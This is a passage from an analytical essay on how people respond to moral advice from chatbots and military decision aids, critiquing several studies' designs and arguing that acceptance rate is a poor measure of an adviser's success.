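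The chatbot's record didn't matter either. In an earlier experiment, some participants first got useless advice from a version of it, such as daily interpretive dance for someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. They rated it as much less trustworthy, but its later, sensible-sounding advice swayed them just as much. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check moral advice for obvious nonsense and defer to it if they find none.

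This seems to conflict with the IMPACT experiments, in which an agent's reasons helped students reject its bad plans. But those students could check the reasons against intelligence reports. People who read an argument about whether one life may be sacrificed for five have nothing comparable to check it against.

### Right advice for the wrong reasons

A person can agree with a recommendation but not with the reasons for it. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied which kind of agreement people look for in an adviser. Their 121 participants completed a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three chatbots. One dilemma was whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Someone who puts family first would see these replies:

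- **Same decision, same reasons.** Keep the family time, because being present is how you care for your children.
- **Same decision, different reasons.** Keep the family time, because turning this job down leaves you free for a bigger offer later.
- **Different decision, same reasons.** Take the promotion, because the money is how you will care for your children.

Participants most often said they would consult the third chatbot (40%), followed by the first (31%) and the second (29%). Park and colleagues suggest that people seeking advice may value an alternative grounded in their own values.

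A simpler explanation is that two chatbots split the vote by recommending the family time, while only one recommended the promotion. Suppose participants ignored the reasons and preferred the promotion 40% of the time. The third chatbot would get all of those choices, and the other two would share the remaining 60%, which is almost exactly what happened. The researchers can't rule this out, because they inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire and did not ask what the person would actually do. Only the two family-time chatbots gave different reasons for the same decision, and they were chosen 31% and 29% of the time, which is not a reliable difference. The researchers had also written replies that recommended the other decision for the other reasons, and including those would have balanced the choice.

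The results on reliance are more solid. When participants considered using the same chatbots for new tasks, they rejected all three 12% of the time if the chatbot would only advise them, 27% if it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% if it would act on their behalf. Participants were clearly more willing to hear a chatbot's advice than to let it act for them, though the choices were hypothetical and the drafting tasks differed from the others.

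### Why acceptance is a poor measure of success

The cadets' adviser moved people towards two contradictory recommendations, and its designers could have counted both as successes if they had measured only how many people it moved. Holbrook's robot changed most people's minds by disagreeing at random. An adviser can therefore have a high acceptance rate even when its advice is useless. The bias towards agreement in the vehicle experiments also shows that a fuller display can raise acceptance without helping people catch bad advice.

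Acceptance also doesn't show why someone complied. In an experiment reported in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), people could pay to punish others for selfish choices, and they punished more harshly when the selfish person had ignored advice to be generous than when that person had received no advice. An operator who expects similar treatment has a reason to obey a moral warning even if it seems mistaken, especially if the software records every override, as Arkin's design does.

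Rejecting advice can also be a good result. Several cadets acknowledged that option 5 would kill fewer people and still refused it, because soldiers had signed up to fight and civilians had not. They understood the projected outcome but disagreed with the adviser about what mattered. Counting their refusals as failures assumes that the adviser had the right values.

When the disagreement is about facts, experimenters can count hits and correct rejections separately. Disagreements about values have no answer key, but experimenters can still measure whether operators can say who would die under each option, whether they would choose the same way if the arguments came in a different order, and whether they stand by the decision a month later. The last measure isn't enough by itself. The shifts that Teng and colleagues found lasted two weeks, yet people rated the persuasive chatbot as no more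 convincing than the neutral one, which suggests they hadn't noticed its influence.

### Showing competing values side by side

Tossell and colleagues recommend that moral advisers present trade-offs openly and show competing values at the same time. Their results give some reason to try this, because the cadets tended to follow whichever message came last, and neither case comes last when an adviser presents both together.

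They did not test the idea, however, since no cadet saw both recommendations at once. The cadets saw the casualties for all five options from the start, and about half still changed their choice after reading a message about which number to minimise. Seeing the trade-off evidently wasn't enough to make their choices stable. Adding the two arguments might help, or cadets might pick whichever argument supported the choice they already preferred.

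Park and colleagues come closest to a test, because their participants saw conflicting advice side by side. But they recorded which chatbot people preferred rather than what people decided, so their experiment can't show whether the comparison improved judgement. The drone advisers in *Runtime Advocates* can also disagree openly, but no operators have tried them.

A proper test would randomly assign people to see no advice, one recommendation, both recommendations in sequence (in either order), or both together. If showing both together halved the share of people who changed their choice, from about 48% to 24%, the researchers would need roughly 65 people in each group, more than in the whole cadet study, to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

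Showing both sides also carries a risk in war, where some options are not legitimate. Option 5 sacrifices every civilian to save every soldier, and the laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians regardless of how many lives they would save. A screen that presented a well-written argument for this option could make a crime look like one reasonable view among several. Tossell and colleagues also suggest building fixed ethical limits into such systems. The software would then have to remove unlawful options before comparing the rest.
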